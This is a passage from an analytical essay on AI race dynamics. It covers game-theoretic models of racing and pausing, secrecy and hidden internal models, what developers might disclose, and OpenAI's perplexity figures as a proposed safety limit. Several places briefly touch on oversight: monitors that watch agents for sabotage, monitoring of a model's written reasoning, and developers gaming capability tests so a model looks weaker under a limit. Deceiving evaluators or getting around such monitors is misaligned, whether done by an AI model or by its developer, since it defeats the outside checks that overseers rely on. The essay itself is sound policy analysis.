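Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question this assumption. They point out that a state might need a very long lead to dominate a rival. If AI progress came in levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. For instance, a state would still need factories to produce large numbers of weapons.

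Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could build up such a lead. Pushing the frontier forward may get harder while catching up stays fairly easy, because followers can train on the answers of the leader's models. Followers can also steal the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. As a last resort, a state about to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

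Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and overcame nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. Katzke and Futerman think racing would be a mistake even if both conditions held, partly because rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.

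The main counterargument is that AI could speed up its own development. A system that discovers better training algorithms could help build a successor that discovers even better ones, and a small lead could then grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, and the case for it has become stronger since they wrote. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages are arguably already visible, because AI agents now do so much of the coding in AI development.

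Experts also disagree about what such a lead would be worth. Some fear that AI could find a rival's missile submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict.

Publishing methods should make domination much less likely, and so lower W, if domination takes a lead of several years. But if a lead of a few weeks is enough, publishing methods six months late barely reduces the winner's advantage.

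The reward for finishing first may matter more to each state's choice than the danger of racing does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which two actors get 3 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, or 1 once the risk of catastrophe is included. Even then, racing is the better choice whatever the other actor does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Holding back together becomes an equilibrium only if the value of racing alone falls below 3, as it might if the winner couldn't dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of these numbers is meaningful.

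### Why companies race in Gan's model

Companies compete for a smaller prize than world domination, and customers can switch to a model released later. The earlier estimates of what a month of delay is worth come from Gan's model of how much this competition speeds companies up.

Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It spends 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A company's payoff is

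e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + prize × chance of winning it).

H is the total hazard from all three companies, and e^(−H) is the chance of no catastrophe. T is the number of months the company takes to get through takeoff, r is its impatience (0.25 per cent a month), and B is what the company is worth without the prize. The prize makes up half of everything at stake. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning it, from 33 per cent if all three companies are level to 55 per cent if it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

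A company weighs each extra month of delay against the hazard it would remove. If a common rule set the same research share for every company to maximise their combined payoff, they would accept another month as long as it lowered H by at least 0.0025, which is just enough to make up for their impatience.

Racing companies need a much larger reduction in H before they will slow down, for two reasons. A catastrophe at one company destroys what all three have at stake, but each counts only its own loss, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. Slowing down also gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075. So a racing company slows down only if an extra month lowers H by about 0.083, or 33 times as much as under a common rule.

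| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with the prize a quarter of what is at stake | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, with the prize awarded by lot | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
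| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's example, assumed a research share of 50 per cent, and set the strength of the contest for the prize to produce that share. The model can therefore show what would follow if the contest were weaker, but it isn't evidence that the contest is this strong.

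The research shares in the last two rows look oddly small. Companies can still finish because their computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months each has nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. The shares are also small because the model leaves out any income companies earn from better systems along the way. Real companies have salaries and loans to pay and would give up a great deal by nearly stopping research for years, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

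Shrinking the prize can slow the race even if some of the prize remains. In the model, halving the prize's share of what is at stake lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. This is probably the model's most relevant result for real openness, which is more likely to reduce the winner's reward than to abolish it.

The share of the problem due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Awarding the prize by lot, which removes the contest, closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If companies first have to count the harm they do to each other, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average is 44 per cent, so reducing the prize achieves less when takeoff is safer.

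When there are more companies, each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total harm. For a company among four, an extra month must lower H by 0.106 to be worthwhile, compared with 0.050 for a company among two.

One company slowing down alone doesn't achieve much. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

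### What happens if everyone publishes at once

The same model gives Gan's result, mentioned earlier, that immediate publication by everyone would slow the race as much as a common rule. The shared frontier advances with the companies' average amount of research, z, and each has a one in three chance of the prize whatever it does. The payoff becomes

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + prize ÷ 3).

If one company in an ordinary race does a little more research, it gets the full benefit of finishing sooner and also improves its chance of winning the prize. Its extra work raises the total hazard a third as much as it would rise if all three companies did the same.

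If everyone publishes, the extra work raises the average by only a third as much. The hazard still goes up by a third, but now the company's own finishing date also moves forward by only a third as much, and its chance of winning doesn't change. It therefore does more research only if

⅓ × (value of the time saved − cost of the added hazard) > 0.

The third does not affect whether this is above zero. That leaves the companies with the comparison they would make under a common rule, so they stop at the same point. The same would be true of ten or a hundred companies if they all published everything.

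This works without an agreement about speed, but only if companies publish everything immediately, and real releases are late and partial. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too. Gan adds that nothing in this arrangement forces companies to publish. A company that read everything and published nothing would have the others' discoveries plus its own, so each company would be tempted to hold something back.

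### Complete and partial sharing

Evenly matched developers are careful in Gan's model but reckless in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because only in the latter can they still get ahead. Gan's model fixes the share spent on safety, so no developer can gain by cutting it. Real companies could gain by cutting theirs, even after reading all of each other's papers.

Partial sharing may shrink a leader's advantage. Suppose a company does research 10 per cent faster than its two rivals for 18 months. If everyone keeps their findings secret, it ends up 1.8 months ahead, and in Gan's contest its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 to 36.4 per cent. If everyone publishes each finding after three months, only the company's last three months of work are still private, so it is about nine days ahead and has a 33.8 per cent chance.

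Now suppose the company researches at the same speed as its rivals but skips two months of safety tests before release. It finishes two months ahead and has a 36.7 per cent chance, however much everyone publishes. Publishing after three months removes most of the reward for faster research but none of the reward for skipping tests.

Openness can make skipping tests more tempting. If the first company to finish always wins, a company six months behind gains nothing by skipping two months of tests. But if published methods let it catch up with the leader, skipping those tests could win it the race. Partial sharing could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete sharing, though this is an inference, since none of the models includes partial sharing.

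If publishing also makes the prize small enough, a close race need not be dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two level teams take full precautions when decisiveness times enmity is 2 or less. If decisiveness is 6, enmity has to be a third or less, so two developers made level by published methods would each have to value the other's safe success at least two thirds as much as their own. Two companies that expect to divide a market might value each other's success that much, but two hostile states probably wouldn't.

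### Where the prize may go instead

Publishing methods may only change which company gets the reward. If every company can train equally good models, the profits may go to the one with the most data centres or the most existing customers. A large cloud provider, for example, could offer a rival's published design to its own customers the following week.

Whether companies would still race depends on how they win this new prize. If it goes to whoever owns the most chips, regardless of who finishes first, companies have little reason to hurry, much like in the lottery in Gan's model. But investors may lend money for data centres to whichever company seems to be ahead, and customers may stay with the first good product they try. A short head start would then be valuable even if the methods behind it were public.

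Publishing methods also shares the prize only with developers that can use them. A company or country without enough chips may benefit from cheaper AI products, but it gets none of the profits or military power. For such a government, W may stay close to 1. Profit sharing could give it part of the prize, but publication alone wouldn't. Gan's calculation leaves out this case because it assumes a fixed number of companies, each with the same chance of winning.

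States may also doubt that the winner will share. Suppose two equally capable states each promise to share the benefits if they win. W is 0.3 if the winner keeps its promise and 1 if not. With the other values from the first example, a state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too only if it thinks the rival is at least 75 per cent likely to keep its promise.

Rivals who fear domination would find it hard to trust each other to share their methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state may start a war to stop a rival from building AGI, especially if the rival can't convincingly promise not to use it for domination. Published methods are more reliable than a promise because a state can't take them back, but they don't prove that it will publish its next ones. Even if each state fully believed that the other would share, a joint race would still be an equilibrium at W = 0.3,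 so each would also need to trust the other to pause.

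## Hidden progress, sudden jumps and the difficulty of pausing together

Trusting a rival to pause is harder when developers work in secret, because neither can see whether the other has really slowed down.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from this exchange to model why companies fail to stop. Their other paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, shows how hidden progress can undermine a joint slowdown.

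### Breakthroughs and unveilings

Secrecy can lead to sudden jumps in two ways. A developer may find a method that nobody else has and pull ahead. This is a real change in capability, and the advantage lasts until others find or copy the method. A developer may also make steady progress in private and then release a model that shows all of it at once. The developer's capability doesn't change that day, but outsiders learn that the frontier was further ahead than they thought.

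Publishing methods would shorten the advantage from a breakthrough, while regular news about capabilities would be enough to prevent a sudden unveiling.

A secret method can produce a large jump without giving its developer a long lead. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which take time to think before they answer, came from something like a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's own views, lists an estimate that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. If methods normally improve threefold a year, that is about two years of progress. But the Chinese company DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less computing power and perhaps by training on other models' answers.

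### How much a year of secrecy can hide

Researchers measure this kind of progress with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a developer needs a third as much computing power as last year to reach the same capability, its effective compute is three times its actual compute.

Suppose a developer releases a model, works in secret for a year, and then releases another trained with the same amount of computing power. If methods improve threefold a year, the new model has three times the effective compute of the old one, and if they improve sixfold, it has six times as much. Outsiders who watched only the developer's data centres would have had no warning of the increase.

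| Yearly improvement in methods | Gain after 3 hidden months | Gain after 6 hidden months | Gain after 12 hidden months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Outsiders would be less surprised if other developers had released better models during the year, because they would already expect much of the gain.

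The yearly rate is very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and ranges from 2 to 50 across families of models. The Epoch AI post gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. On that range, a year of secrecy could hide a gain of between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, suggests the rate could be higher still.

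These estimates may overstate how much progress a leader can hide. They measure how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls, and some of that fall comes from developers training small models on the answers of larger ones. This lets developers match existing capabilities with less computing power, but it doesn't advance the frontier.

Secrecy also makes the rate harder to estimate. The Epoch AI post says that one of its author's papers assumed, incorrectly, that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

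A hidden method may also help some developers more than others. The post describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in one about 30 times larger. If the advantage of new methods generally grows with scale like this, a breakthrough helps developers with plenty of chips most.

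### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety also advances, at a fixed speed g below the firms' full speed of 1. Safety here could represent progress in safety research or how well institutions have prepared.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

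Each firm earns profits at a rate of

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms earn more when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, each firm's choice depends on both firms' positions. If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are level and far above it, waiting isn't worthwhile, so they race. When one firm is ahead, the one behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to stop and wait for the other.

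### When pacing together pays more than racing together

Suppose both firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, each firm's capability grows at speed g, so profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no danger. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. In units of current yearly profit, pacing forever is worth

P = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)].

If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. With a constant hazard λ, racing forever is worth

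R = 1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. They prefer to pace if the hazard they avoid is at least as large as this growth. If the hazard rises during a race, λ is the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

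Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher level of danger. Suppose a leader is at the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps going at full speed either way. So the leader slows down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. This gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing isn't |
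| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing isn't |

For example, suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.25, with time in years. Profits grow by about 22 per cent a year if both firms race and 10.5 per cent if both pace. The lower limit is a hazard of 0.10, or a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster per year of racing, and the upper limit is 0.25, or about 22 per cent.

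At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the firms would race even if they could see everything and trusted each other completely, because racing would make them more money. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the leader is three months ahead. Racing immediately is worth 5.0 times the leader's current yearly profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 6.2 times that profit if both then pace, but only 4.8 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which American developers increasingly agree that a slowdown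 may be necessary but each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

### How a lag rewards cheating

So far, each firm can see the other's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a model internally and when the model becomes public. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and races from then on.

A cheating firm can go at full speed for a time L before its rival notices. The rival is still moving at speed g, so the cheater builds a lead of

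L × (1 − g).

If L is six months and g is 0.5, the lead is three months. The rival then starts racing too, but both are now equally fast, so the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

When the hazard is a constant λ, the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

with a = r + λ − α + βg and b = r + λ − α + β. This counts from the day the cheater first deploys what it built in secret. Here a describes the period when the rival's public models still reflect pacing, and b the period after that. A longer lag makes the first period longer and cheating more valuable.

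Firms can sustain pacing when the lag L is no longer than L*, the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same, so that B(L*) = P. This condition applies when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. If it is (1 − g)α or more, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

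With the numbers from the illustration, the longest lag that still allows pacing is:

| Hazard while racing | Chance of disaster per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5% | None |
| 0.11 | 10.4% | About 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11.3% | About 11 months |
| 0.15 | 13.9% | About 2 years and 4 months |
| 0.20 | 18.1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.25 or more | 22.1% or more | Any lag |

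A lag of several months therefore matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. If they fear racing much more, they can keep pacing despite considerable secrecy. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which each may learn late that the other has stopped. Firms can't restart once they stop, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each sees the other's decision immediately, they always stop eventually, provided that the danger comes to outweigh the profit from continuing. A firm near that point can stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival finds out late, the firm that stops first loses ground while the rival keeps advancing the frontier. If the average delay is long enough, both may race until disaster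 is certain.

Even with perfect visibility, rivals are less careful than a single firm would be. In one numerical example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm without an active rival would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms might continue until 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high.

### How far internal models were ahead in 2026

There is good evidence that developers have had better models than the public ones, but much less evidence of how far ahead those models were. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites on the gap between internal and public capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in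 AI Regulation* (2026), regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do.

Outsiders learned of one such model by accident in March 2026, when a data leak exposed drafts about Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model* (2026) first reported the leak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, the drafts called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April, Anthropic announced a preview for just over 40 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months.

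When Anthropic unveiled Mythos, outsiders suddenly saw progress the company had already made. Mythos may also have been ahead of rival models in hacking ability, but that is Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic couldn't see everything its rivals had developed privately, and OpenAI was already working on models with similar abilities.

In August Anthropic disclosed another internal model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model was noticeably better than Anthropic's released models at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it regularly trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so an unreleased model isn't in itself a sign that a developer is hiding a lead.

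The strongest claims come from an Axios report in November, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today, the report described the companies' unreleased models as far more capable than their public ones. Yeni Şafak adds that the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A substantial gap between unreleased and public models is hard to dismiss given so many sources, but they are anonymous, and neither account gives the size of the gap in months or on a common scale.

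The lag that matters in the model is also shorter than the time until release if outsiders can see what an unreleased AI system can do. According to both accounts, an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an unreleased OpenAI system helped prove hundreds of other results. Rivals can learn something from such results about a hidden system's abilities in mathematics, but little about its other abilities.

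The lag could grow if companies keep more of their best models internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and only a fifth expected companies to release them. Holding back a dangerous model may protect the public from misuse, but it makes a joint slowdown harder to verify unless the company tells others what the model can do.

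Real internal models also differ from those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which neither earn money nor cause danger until they are deployed. Anthropic uses Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data. A cheater could use a hidden model to build the next one faster, so its lead might be larger than L × (1 − g). Hidden models can also be dangerous, and Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If cheating caused danger sooner than the paper assumes, a profit-seeking firm would have somewhat less reason to cheat.

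*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends looking at what a model is used for inside a company, such as AI research or safety testing, whether or not the public can use it. A company that releases a model could still be using it to speed up its own research in ways that rivals can't see.

### When visibility makes pausing harder

Showing rivals a new capability can also make them hurry, especially if they learn from it that the race is close. *Racing to Ruin* finds that two firms may keep racing even when both would rather stop, because each thinks its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or never stop.

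Faster news of a rival's stop can discourage firms from stopping at these intermediate levels of trust. If the news takes a long time to arrive, waiting for it is dangerous, so a firm may prefer to stop straight away. When the news arrives sooner, waiting is less dangerous, and each firm is tempted to let the other go first. Stopping immediately is then no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when news arrives fast enough that a firm can expect its rival to follow almost at once. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, although very fast detection still helps.

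Breakthroughs create another difficulty that neither model includes. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose exactly how fast their capability grows, so any unexpected gain is proof of cheating. Real researchers sometimes find a much better method without working harder. If a developer's effective compute triples during an agreed slowdown, its rivals may not know whether it was lucky or broke the agreement. A rival that always responds by racing would end the slowdown even if the discovery was honest.

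Progress is also hard to measure. Anthropic reported in August that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities. Even an outside evaluator with full access could have the same trouble, and might notice a jump only some time after it happened.

### What publishing methods would add

The condition on L depends on how soon rivals can see each other's capabilities, so openness about capabilities is enough to meet it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without revealing how the firm built it. Publishing a training method without its results would do little to shorten the lag.

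If a developer can explain a sudden gain by showing that a new algorithm made its training three times as efficient, its rivals have less reason to suspect that it has been racing. But it could show this privately to a trusted evaluator, without publishing the method. Publication also wouldn't reliably expose a cheater, because a developer that secretly breaks an agreement on speed could also withhold its methods.

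Sharing methods could do more after an honest breakthrough. Under the pacing strategy, the leader waits for its rival to catch up before they continue together. In the illustration, a rival three months behind needs six months to catch up, because the leader is still moving at half speed. If the leader instead shares the method to close the gap immediately, its position is still worth about 6.2 times its current yearly profit. It loses some profit to a stronger rival now, but no longer has to give up ground during six months of waiting. So within an agreement, sharing a breakthrough might cost the leader almost nothing and remove the rival's reason to break the slowdown.

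Publication would also reach developers outside the agreement, and it may make racing more attractive. If published methods raised every developer's full speed by a fifth but did not speed up safety progress, the firms in the illustration with constant hazard would prefer pacing only if the yearly risk from racing was at least 13 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent. If publication instead helped safety researchers enough to raise g from 0.5 to 0.6, this threshold would fall to 7.7 per cent.

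## Sharing safety information without sharing methods

Rivals who want to slow down together need to know how capable each other's systems are, but they mostly don't need to know how anyone built them. If the other benefits of openness don't depend on sharing methods either, a developer could provide them while keeping its methods secret and its lead intact. Bostrom favoured this kind of partial openness. He thought outsiders should be able to contribute to a developer's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, but he was much less sure about publishing code and science.

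### What each kind of disclosure gives away

In the table, an overseer is anyone who checks a developer from outside, such as an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator.

| What the developer discloses | What a rival gains | What an overseer gains | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Less safety research to do itself | A chance to test whether they work | A training method, if the technique is one |
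| Results of capability tests | A target, and an idea of how far behind it is | A way to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough | The news that something is possible |
| Pace of progress | An idea of how close the race is | Some warning of when stronger systems will arrive | Which kinds of research are paying off |
| Incidents and failures | A warning about flaws it may share | Evidence of how safeguards work in practice | Details of the system's design or security |
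| Goals and governance | Very little | Standards to hold the developer to | Plans for products and releases |
| Training methods | A shorter route to a comparable system | Reasons to expect good or bad behaviour | The whole recipe, if the overseer can't keep it secret |

A developer can often report a result without explaining how it was achieved. A rival learns from OpenAI's account of GPT-Red that training a model against an automated attacker makes it harder to trick, and roughly how much harder. The rival might then decide to build its own attacker, but it would still have to work out how.

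Of the items in the table, incident reports seem to offer the best tradeoff between improving safety and revealing methods. Developers who copy each other's designs may share a flaw, and a warning about it seldom helps anyone build a stronger model.

### Why outsiders might matter more for safety

A developer that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out because customers complain or leave, but one that overrates its model's safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Its staff also have reasons to believe the model is safe, since they built it and want to release it.

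Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems automating AI research in a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

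Developers may also choose wording that suits them. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

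Outsiders make mistakes too. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders who would suffer from a catastrophe but earn nothing from a release also have more reason to work on safety than the developer does. Preventing a catastrophe is a public good, so a developer that funds prevention gets only a small part of the benefit.

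Bostrom initially objected that secrecy keeps out help with capability as well as safety. If openness speeds up both equally, safety work will be no further along when a dangerous system arrives. Suppose a developer does 90 units of capability research and 10 of safety research, and outsiders would add 10 units in total. If the outsiders divide their effort as the developer does, both grow by 10 per cent. If they spend half of it on safety, capability research grows by about 6 per cent and safety research by 50 per cent.

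Openness favours safety if outsiders spend a larger share of their effort on safety than the developer does. Their independence and interests suggest that they would. But Bostrom also pointed out that safety work is likely to be fairly open anyway, so publishing AI research more widely would help capability research more. A developer can favour safety by sharing what safety researchers need and withholding the rest.

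### When a safety technique improves the product

Sharing only safety work is harder when a safety technique also makes a system more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach a system a goal that was too hard to write down by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the system to do what the second model rates highly. The researchers presented this as a step towards safe AI, because a system with a badly written goal may pursue the wrong thing.

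OpenAI later used the technique on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to answers from the original. The training also made answers more truthful and less offensive. ChatGPT was built on the same technique, so anyone who had followed this safety research had also learned how to make a popular product.

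Spillover like this shrinks a lead only if the leader alone had the technique or if laggards gain more from it. It can also do some good, because even careless developers will adopt a safety technique that their customers like.

Other safety work should do much less to improve AI products. A monitor that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage uses computing power and adds little that a customer would notice. A developer could publish the monitor without losing much of its lead, but its rivals would have less reason to use it.

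### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed how much the company's models had improved at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposes a common measure that developers could base limits on.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training data. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity, L, and lower is better. For instance, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has losses of 0.69 and 1.39, so L is 1.04. The third column below shows e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.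 Pachocki reported results on OpenAI's internal codebase.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he doesn't name | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't specify |

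AI progress accelerated sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks AI could produce many pretraining discoveries in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that they won't go beyond until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared standards for testing such models, and for attacking the safety arguments made for them, to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches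 Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he proposed neither a figure for the first limit nor a date.

The essay lists several weaknesses of the measure. One is serious for a limit: perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, including the reasoning that made recent models so much more capable. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all the progress in those years. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Close to that floor, a small fall in perplexity would correspond to a large gain in intelligence, so successive limits would have to be closer together.

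Comparing developers is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using bits per byte, which is log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token). Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with four bytes per token, and another has 0.65 with three. The first predicts the text better, at 0.29 bits per byte compared with 0.31, even though its log-perplexity is higher.

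Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft can now place itself on OpenAI's curve. OpenAI acknowledged that competitors would see its position more clearly, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

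The figures reveal no architecture, training data or algorithm. But a rival that had lost interest in pretraining while OpenAI's figures were flat now knows that pretraining is producing gains again, and could move people and chips back to it.

They also don't let a rival verify restraint. OpenAI chose which models to report, and most outsiders can't repeat the test on its private code. Developers who cheat on a test normally make a model look better, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look worse. They could leave out their best model or test it on text it predicts badly. An outside evaluator would need access to every large training run and control of the test data.

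### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

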